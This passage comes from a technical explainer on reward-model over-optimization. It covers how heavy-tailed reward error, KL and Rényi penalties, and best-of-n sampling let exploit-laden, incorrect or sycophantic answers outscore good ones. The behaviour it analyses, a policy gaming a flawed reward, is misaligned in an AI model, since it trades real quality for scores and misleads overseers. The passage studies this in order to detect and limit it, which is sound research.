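Another group, Zhang and colleagues, adapted the attack to the Llama-based reward model in their study of Rényi penalties. They used a penalty coefficient of 1 and answers of up to 512 tokens. With a KL penalty, the estimated moment-generating function of the rewards grew faster than that of a standard normal distribution. The attacked model's score kept rising with the divergence, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. A Rényi penalty of order 4 reduced the excess in the upper tail.

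These rewards came from policies trained under attack, whereas the threshold depends on the base policy. A policy that has only partly learned an exploit can have a long upper tail because some answers use the exploit and others don't. A reward can also have a moment-generating function that grows faster than a normal distribution's without being heavy-tailed. An exponential reward is not heavy-tailed, but when it is rescaled to mean zero and variance 1, its moment-generating function at s = 0.5 is 1.21, compared with 1.13 for the normal. Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

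### From the reward to the error

If X and V are independent, the upper tail of U is at least as heavy as that of X. For any level c,

P(U > x) ≥ P(X > x + c) · P(V > −c),

and we can choose c so that the last factor is positive. A reward with a Gaussian tail would therefore rule out an independent exponential error.

If X and V are not independent, X can have an exponential upper tail that no plot of U would show. This can happen when some very bad answers receive ordinary scores. If V has an exponential lower tail and X cancels it, U can be Gaussian, and an optimal policy then exists at every β. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, in which U is light-tailed although X and V are both heavy-tailed, but consider it unusual.

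The opposite mistake is to find an exponential tail in U and attribute it to error when it comes from true utility. Problems with checkable answers make it possible to tell the difference. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the rewards of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. If both are Gaussian and correct answers have the higher mean but the smaller spread, best-of-n improves at first and later gets worse. The highest incorrect reward catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

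n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000 draws. They report that experiments with real reward-model scores are consistent with their theory.

If both groups have purely exponential rewards, the group with the smaller rate sets the threshold. Like the sycophantic answers in the earlier example, that group gets nearly all of the optimal policy's probability as β approaches the threshold. The same measured λ can therefore lead to nearly all answers being correct or nearly all being incorrect, depending on which group has the smaller rate. Yano and colleagues also estimate the two distributions without correctness labels, by fitting two Gaussians to the combined scores and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. That method assumes Gaussian tails, so it can't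 test for exponential ones. With labels, one could draw many answers to a single problem and compare the mean excess of correct and incorrect answers at several cutoffs.
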